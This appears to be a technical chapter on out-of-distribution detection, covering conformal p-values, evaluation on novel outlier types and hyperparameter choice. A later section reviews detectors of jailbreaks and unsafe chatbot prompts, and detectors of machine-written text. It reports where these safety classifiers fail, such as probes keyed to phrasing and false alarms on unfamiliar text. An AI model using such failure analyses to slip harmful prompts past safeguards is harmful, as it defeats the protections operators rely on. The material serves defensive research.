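A 2026 extension, *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao), uses information about when or where an input arrived. Attacks on a network may cluster at certain hours, for instance, so the same score is more suspicious then. The method divides each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. It pairs each new input with a verified inlier that gets the same weight, and uses these partners to estimate the number of false alarms. Suppose that at some cutoff, 40 new inputs have a weighted p-value below both the cutoff and their partner's, while 3 partners have one below both the cutoff and their new input's. The estimated share of false alarms is then (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method also includes a way to choose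 among models. Its main drawback is that it needs one extra verified inlier for every input tested.

### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees fail if new inliers differ systematically from the held-out ones. A new camera or a change of season can raise every score, and with it the false positive rate. Plotting the p-values of recent inputs is a simple check. If most inputs are inliers and nothing has changed, about a tenth of the p-values should fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If many more than a tenth fall below 0.1, either outliers have become common or the inliers have changed, and inspecting a sample can help show which.

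A builder who knows how the inliers have changed can compensate by giving some calibration inputs more weight than others. *Almost Controlled* (2026) finds that the false discovery rate of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can then slightly exceed its target. In one calculation with 32 inputs and a target of 10%, the rate reached 11.1%.

A calibration set of related examples is less informative than an equally large set of independent ones. Ten thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent examples than to ten thousand, so the sampling errors in the table above would be far too small for them. It is better to hold out many whole videos, patients or machines.

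Outliers mixed in with the held-out inliers reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples labelled as inliers are really outliers, and they have the ten highest scores. A threshold at the tenth-largest score is then above every true inlier in the set. The detector will raise almost no false alarms, but it will miss outliers that are only slightly less extreme than those ten. Someone can check the 50 highest-scoring examples by hand and remove the confirmed outliers. Strange-looking inliers have to stay in the set, because similar ones will arrive later.

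Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to inliers as a whole. If LaPerms make up 0.5% of the cats, a detector can flag every LaPerm and still have a false positive rate below 1%. A separate threshold for each group solves this if there are enough held-out examples of each. When there are no clear groups, *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers p-values for deciding whether an input is unusual given some of its features. For example, a test might flag a £5,000 payment from one customer but not from another.

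### Testing on novel types

A random split of labelled outliers puts the same types of outlier, and often near copies of the same incident, in both training and testing. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) measured how much this overstates a classifier's performance in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets. The first supplies inliers, the second supplies outliers for training a classifier or setting a threshold, and the third supplies outliers for the final test only. They used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, and averaged each method's results over 308 combinations.

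A classifier separated the first two datasets almost perfectly. When the third dataset replaced the second, its accuracy fell to 68%. Half the test images were inliers, so guessing would give 50%. If the classifier still accepted nearly all the inliers, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

Other methods also did worse than earlier papers had suggested. ODIN, which adjusts the input and the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier, did best on large, varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Nearest neighbours did well on small images such as digits, but little better than guessing on larger ones. These experiments predate the strong pre-trained features now available, so the accuracies are out of date, but the procedure is still sound. Most methods set their threshold using the second dataset, so a low accuracy can mean a badly placed threshold rather than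 a poor ranking.

Someone with one collection of labelled outliers can run a similar test by leaving out one type at a time:

1. Remove every example of the type from training and from the data for choosing settings.
2. Train the detector and set its threshold on held-out inliers.
3. Measure recall on the missing type and on held-out examples of the known types.
4. Repeat for each type, and report every result as well as the average.

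Closely related types should be left out together. In the data on misused mobile-phone frequencies, a detector trained on one narrowband type could also detect the other, so leaving out only one of them would make the detector look better at finding novel types than it is. The results are also imprecise when a type has few examples. If the detector catches 14 of 20, the estimated recall is 70% with a standard error of about 10 points. After testing, the final detector can be trained on all the types, which should make it somewhat better at detecting novel ones than the tested versions.

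Simple artificial images are a useful additional test. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes 17 "unit tests" for image detectors, each with 400 images of one kind, such as a single plain colour. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and a good detector should fail none. The paper leaves these tests out of its averages because they don't use a varied set of photographs. Some detectors mostly passed the test with plain colours but failed completely on plain black, which a camera can produce when its lens is covered.

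### Choosing settings without outliers

Without outliers, a builder can measure a detector's false positive rate but not its recall. Any choice of hyperparameters can reach the same false positive rate with a suitable threshold, so the builder can't use held-out inliers to tell whether a one-class SVM needs a wider kernel or an autoencoder needs a smaller code. Hayashi and colleagues say that a genuine one-class method must not use other classes, even to set its threshold.

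Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing settings on the test outliers. A one-class method tuned this way has hidden supervision from labels, even though its training data contained none. The tuning also inflates the reported results. If 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 80% and chance moves each measured value by about 3 points, the best of them will appear to reach almost 86%. If the settings do differ in quality, the chosen one may work well only on the outlier types in the test. It is also unfair to compare the tuned method with a classifier left at its default settings. Choosing settings on one set of outlier types and reporting results on others, as in OD-test, removes much of this bias but still uses labels.

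Researchers have tried several ways to choose without looking at the test outliers, with mixed results.

| Rule for choosing | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest reconstruction error on held-out inliers | On chest X-rays, favoured codes of about 512 numbers, although 4 worked best |
| Lowest validation loss with the CMS Collaboration's Wasserstein training | Coincided with the best detection of simulated particles |
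| Highest ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features | Correlated strongly with detection of product defects |
| Settings tuned with outliers on CIFAR-10, then reused | Mean AUROC of 89.9% over five image datasets |
| Most new inputs flagged | Too many false positives, as Liang and colleagues found |
| Widest gap between inliers and a few labelled outliers | Often close to the best available model in the tests by Liang and colleagues |

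The first two rules both use a training loss but had opposite results, probably because only the CMS Collaboration's loss also depends on points other than the inliers. A rule is more likely to work if it tests the detector on something other than inliers. One such test is Steinwart and colleagues' artificial task of separating inliers from samples drawn from a chosen reference distribution.

For someone with no outliers, reusing settings from a similar problem is probably the most practical choice. The builder can also train detectors with several reasonable settings, convert each one's scores to ranks among the held-out inliers, and average the ranks, then use a second held-out set to choose the threshold for the average. The average won't match the best setting, but it reduces the effect of a single bad one.

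### The one-class CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Outside data can help a method as much as hidden tuning can. Hayashi and colleagues examined the April 2024 version of a public leaderboard for one-class detection on CIFAR-10, where methods are supposed to learn from a single class. They found that the top nine entries had all used other classes, through a pre-trained network, auxiliary outliers or both. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the 24 entries they list.

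| Rank | Method | AUROC | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLIP with Outlier Exposure | 99.6 | pre-trained network and auxiliary outliers |
| 5 | CLIP without training images | 98.5 | pre-trained network |
| 9 | PANDA | 96.2 | pre-trained network |
| 10 | CSI | 94.3 | none |
| 22 | Reverse Distillation | 86.5 | pre-trained network |

Fourteen of the 24 entries broke the rule as Hayashi and colleagues understand it, including one trained on labelled normal and anomalous images. The team argues that such methods are binary or multi-class classifiers and that researchers should leave them out of comparisons between one-class methods. That description doesn't fit every entry, since CLIP learned from captions rather than class labels. But its training images included cats, trucks and similar subjects, so it had already been trained on images of the nine "unseen" classes.

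Hayashi and colleagues accept that their objection is meaningless for applications, where the goal is to find anomalies by any available means. Someone who wants to detect unusual photographs should use a pre-trained network. The leaderboard is misleading mainly for people whose data look nothing like web photographs, such as vibration readings from a pump. For them, 94.3% is a fairer guide than 99.6% to what in-distribution data alone can achieve on this test. A pre-trained network also doesn't ensure a good result. Reverse Distillation had one and did worse than nine of the ten methods without outside data.

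## Detecting unsafe prompts and machine-written text

Companies that want to catch harmful prompts to their chatbots face the same choice of training data as a bank or a factory. Safe prompts are plentiful and can serve as in-distribution data. The outliers are harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, which people write to make a model ignore its safety rules. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, so no collection of them is complete.

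One possible representation is a text embedding, a feature vector that a separate network computes for a whole text. Another is the language model's own activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes the prompt. A probe is a small classifier, often as simple as logistic regression, trained on these activations without changing the model. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

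### Probes trained on harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was an SVM on the last layer's activations at the prompt's final token (a word or part of a word). Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same two collections, one harmless and one harmful.

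They then tested the probes on prompt sets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table gives averages over the seven models, in percent.

| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar collections | Dolly prompts flagged (harmless) | HarmBench prompts flagged (harmful) | AdvBench prompts flagged (harmful) |
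|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 15.9 | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.3 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless prompts from Dolly more often than harmful ones from the other two sets. Using larger models or reading a different layer didn't help.

Wang and colleagues think the probes learn typical phrasing and alarming words instead of harmfulness. As evidence, they report that a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar collections. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged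 40% to 80% of the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

The evidence that phrasing matters is strong, but this choice of training data may be part of the problem. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could separate the training sets largely by telling questions from instructions, and would then accept AdvBench. This would also explain the false alarms on Dolly, which contains many ordinary questions. The image classifiers described in earlier sections similarly learned colour or compression.

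The language models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether each prompt was safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. These datasets are public and the models may have seen them in training, so the figures could be too high. Still, the models can evidently use information about harm that the probes fail to extract.

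David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combine the two approaches. After the user's prompt, they add a short instruction that asks the model to classify that prompt as malicious or benign, and they train the probe on the activations at the end of the instruction. The model doesn't have to write out its answer. They use 13 collections, nine of which contain harmful prompts, and leave each collection out of training in turn. The next table gives average percentages over the nine harmful collections.

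| Model | AUROC, plain probe | AUROC, with instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, plain probe | Recall at 1% false positives, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 | 93.6 | 30.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.2 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91.7 | 94.9 | 17.8 | 42.0 |

Even the plain probes did far better here than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, with an AUROC of about 98% on AdvBench for all three models. One likely reason is that they trained on up to a dozen collections instead of two, so phrasing alone no longer separated the classes. The other is that a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but not AUROC.

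A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful. On one collection of jailbreaks, Gemma's plain probe had an AUROC of 96.0% but caught only 7.8% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 95% of the Llama probe's alarms at the same false positive rate would be false, even with the added instruction.

David and Fomin also asked the model to sort prompts into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining what the letters meant. On Llama and Gemma, this raised AUROC about as much as naming the real classes. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, recall was higher with the real names, by 28 percentage points on Llama and about 7 on Gemma. David and Fomin caution that recall is noisy at such a strict threshold and that their probes may not detect harm itself.

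### Leaving out a type or a source

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Most of their data came from one collection with 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. With random splits, BERT had an AUROC of 99.7% and a recall of 98.3%. When they held out one type of jailbreak at a time, recall on the five types they tested was 92%, 96%, 96%, 100% and 100%.

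Hawkins and colleagues found the lowest recall on the jailbreak type that least resembled the others. Three of the remaining four types belong to one family, so leaving one out still left two similar types in the training data. Many of the type labels came from a classifier that was just over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of the left-out type probably stayed in the training data under another label.

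More importantly, this study differed from the other two in holding out only the type of jailbreak. The held-out jailbreaks came from the same sources as the training jailbreaks, so a detector could recognise features that the sources share. In the random splits, a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 98.7%. A recall of 92% on a held-out type therefore doesn't suggest similar recall on a new source. A builder with several collections can test for this by leaving out whole collections as well as types.

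### Detectors trained on safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that modelling safe prompts avoids the endless task of listing harmful ones. Their detector, T3, trains on about 40,000 safe prompts from collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. It works as follows:

1. Three pre-trained networks each convert a prompt into an embedding.
2. Around each safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. It records whether the new prompt lies inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.
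3. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. It records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of them.
4. This gives four numbers per embedding, or twelve in all. A one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe prompts, provides the outlier score.

The table compares the version with a one-class SVM with DuoGuard, a safety classifier trained on labelled examples. All figures are percentages.

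| Harmful test set | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, DuoGuard | Harmful texts T3 misses at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4 | 82.7 | 2.0 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8 | 87.9 | 17.2 |
| AdvBench | 95.8 | 82.4 | 17.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2 | 68.2 | 45.4 |
| HarmBench | 81.0 | 80.1 | 58.5 |
| BeaverTails | 60.8 | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| XSTest | 58.0 | 84.2 | 87.6 |

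The paper calls the figures in the last column false positive rates at 95% recall, but they appear to follow the opposite convention for FPR95. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the paper reports 4.35%, which matches 2 of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The paper's claimed reduction in false alarms of up to 40 times is therefore probably a reduction in missed harmful texts.

T3 did best on offensive posts from social media and worst on harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones. The safe test texts were all prompts from the same collections as the training data, so they included no harmless social media posts. A detector that flagged everything written like a post would have done equally well on the offensive posts. The AUROC of over 99% on harmful requests about code has the same problem, because the paper doesn't compare them with harmless requests about code alone.

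The numbers from step 3 also depend on which other prompts are in the test. If a test contains thousands of offensive posts, each post has close neighbours, so its ball is small and unlikely to contain any safe prompts. A single offensive post among safe prompts would have a larger ball, which could easily contain some of them. On four test sets, the reported FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with these numbers and between 21% and 35% without them. T3 could therefore do worse in use, when harmful prompts arrive one at a time.

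*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) models activations instead of text embeddings. The activations come from the last token of the model's answer, so the detector can't flag anything until the model has responded. A sparse autoencoder then converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero. Typically, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are nonzero.

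Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. If $M$ is the set of features it keeps, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the nearest cluster centre, the outlier score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and uses its reconstruction error as the score.

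Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested on three categories of unsafe data: harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, in percent.

| Detector | Trained on unsafe examples | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | no | 90.9 | 61.5 |
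| FreqMask-KM | no | 90.4 | 47.2 |
| Gaussian mixture | no | 90.3 | 60.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 89.3 | 47.7 |
| One-class SVM | no | 85.8 | 44.2 |
| Deep SVDD | no | 49.1 | 5.8 |

The Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance did almost as well as the new methods using ordinary activations, without a sparse autoencoder, so a builder can apparently get most of the benefit from a much simpler model. Chen and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that any successful detector must exploit the sparse structure, at least implicitly.

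They attribute the gap between their detectors and the probe to not assuming that the unsafe distribution is known. In this test, though, the probe had access to labelled unsafe examples, and the comparison didn't hold out any category or source. It therefore measures how much labels help when the outliers are familiar. On an unfamiliar source, the gap could shrink or reverse, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest.

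Detectors of unsafe prompts can also be trained on synthetic outliers, a compromise between using labelled outliers and using none. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a detector for prompts with images, using harmless examples and artificially altered versions of them.

### Unsafe and unusual

A detector trained on safe text finds unusual inputs, which its builder hopes are the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how accurately a finite safe sample determines their detector's decisions. They acknowledge that the bound can't establish whether the detector separates safe from unsafe inputs, because that also depends on the unsafe inputs.

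They tested the assumption by adding two kinds of harmless text that were absent from training: HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions about everyday situations, and a collection of ordinary requests for help. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on familiar safe text, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, depending on the model.

Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic can therefore cause many false alarms. With Gemma, the detector flagged 62% of the new text. If a tenth of harmless traffic were of this kind, the overall false positive rate would be

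$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 62\% = 10.7\%$$

or more than twice the target. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more unsafe inputs through. They advise against using such a detector as the only safeguard.

They then allowed the detector a small labelled sample, made up of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, along with half of the familiar safe data. The detector itself stays the same, but each cluster $c$ gets its own adjustment of the score:

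$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

Logistic regression on the labelled sample sets $a_c$ and $b_c$. In clusters with few labelled examples, these parameters stay close to the values fitted to the whole sample. Using the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged, so only differences in these parameters between clusters can improve AUROC.

The next table shows the effect on FreqMask-KM, in percent. AUROC covers familiar and new harmless text together.

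| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless text flagged before | New harmless text flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26.5 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 0.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.2 | 97.3 | 73.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.2 | 97.8 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 98.5 | 83.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 75.0 | 96.9 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 45.4 | 96.2 | 62.2 | 2.6 |

After the adjustment, FreqMask-KM had a higher AUROC than the supervised classifier on four of the six models, and LearnedMask-LoRA did on all six. With only a handful of labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 73% and 89%.

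The new harmless text only partly explains the low starting values. Before the adjustment, recall at the threshold set on familiar safe text was 0% to 30% in this test, compared with 26% to 68% in the earlier one, and adding harmless text can't change recall at a fixed threshold. The earlier test gave the three unsafe categories equal weight, whereas this one pooled all the examples, so a large category that the detector rarely catches probably dominates the result.

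The adjustment works because unsafe text and new harmless text fall into different clusters. Half of the unsafe examples were in 2 to 9 clusters, and half of the new harmless examples were in 1 to 3 others. The labels are therefore useful mainly for identifying which clusters to trust. One per cent of the data is also more than 500 examples each of unsafe and new harmless text, from the same sources as the test data. A third kind of harmless text, in clusters with no labelled examples, could still set off false alarms. The results show that labelling a small share of the data can correct a known problem, but the experiments didn't test how well the correction works on a new one.

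Ganguly and colleagues dealt with unusual harmless prompts by adding them to the training data. They trained T3 on 3,500 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and tested it on another 1,500 and on 600 toxic prompts. With the one-class SVM, T3 had an AUROC of 93.4%, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. At a false positive rate of 5%, it seems to have missed about a quarter of the toxic prompts. Training this way requires no harmful examples, but someone has to know which harmless prompts the detector is likely to flag by mistake.

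Harmful text that looks ordinary is harder to detect, because collecting more safe text may only confirm that it looks normal. On BeaverTails, for example, T3's AUROC was only 60.8%. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected answers in a collection of human judgements, where the two answers to a prompt may differ by a single word. Every method they tested was close to chance. The preferred answers included profanity, so even the "safe" training data contained some of what the detector was supposed to find. Ganguly and colleagues suggest passing borderline cases to a slower method that reasons about the user's intent.

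Unusual inputs are sometimes the ones to reject. If a company wants its chatbot to discuss only one subject, even a harmless request for a recipe is an outlier. *Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) trained a one-class SVM on the activations of two language models with 3 billion parameters, using 20 prompts about machine learning or AI safety. It used another 20 labelled prompts, half of them off-topic, to set the threshold, and 20 more to test the detector. Activations from some layers gave very good results.

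The test has only ten off-topic prompts, too few to show how reliable the detector is. Even if it caught all ten, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 74%. Pan also compared many layers, which may have inflated the best results. But the task suits a one-class method, because the permitted subject is narrow and anything outside it is unwanted. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all methods could tell mathematics problems from texts about cooking or philosophy.

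### Choosing which class to model

Safe prompts seem the obvious in-distribution class for detecting unsafe prompts because they are common and harmful ones keep changing. For detecting machine-written text, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, treat machine text as in-distribution and human writing as the outlier, though the opposite might seem the obvious choice. They argue that people write in too many styles and on too many subjects for any sample to represent human writing, whereas a limited number of language models produce more uniform text.

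They support this with the average distances between the texts' feature vectors from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. The distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. "Altered" refers to a dataset that includes texts changed to make detection harder.

| Texts compared | Ordinary dataset | Altered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two machine-written texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
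| Two human-written texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| One of each | 1.60 | 0.79 |

In the altered dataset, two human texts were on average further apart than a human text and a machine-written one, so a single cluster would describe human writing poorly. The machine-written texts stayed close together. These distances may partly reflect the network's earlier contrastive training, which can pull some texts together and push others apart.

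Zeng and colleagues also prove that an ordinary classifier can look nearly perfect in training and still fail on a wider range of human writing. Let $q_H$ be the share of texts that people wrote, and let $D$ measure how far the human training texts over-represent some kinds of writing. For any small $\Delta$, some classifier has a training loss within $\Delta$ of the best possible, but its loss on real text exceeds the best possible by more than

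$$0.9\, q_H\, (D+1)\, \Delta$$

Suppose half of all texts are human-written and the training texts come from a domain that makes up 1% of human writing. Then $D$ is 99, and the excess loss on real text is at least 45 times $\Delta$. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training will produce it. A similar argument would apply to machine-written text if the training data covered only a few models.

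The detectors they tried include Deep SVDD, trained with machine-written texts as the inliers. On DeepFake, a dataset of human and machine-written texts, their approach reached an AUROC of 98.3% and an FPR95 of 8.9%. They report that it also worked on text from unfamiliar models and subjects. Training also used a contrastive loss to help separate human from machine-written text. If the negative examples for this loss were human texts, as seems likely, the method is semi-supervised in the terminology used here, and its good results would not come from modelling machine text alone.

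The choice of class also determines which error a builder can control most easily. A threshold set on held-out machine-written text limits how much of it passes as human, but not how often the detector flags human writing as machine-written, which is probably the more serious mistake for a school. To limit that mistake, the school would have to set the threshold on human writing from students like its own. It would also have to keep testing the detector on text from new language models, because text unlike the training models' output is likely to pass as human.
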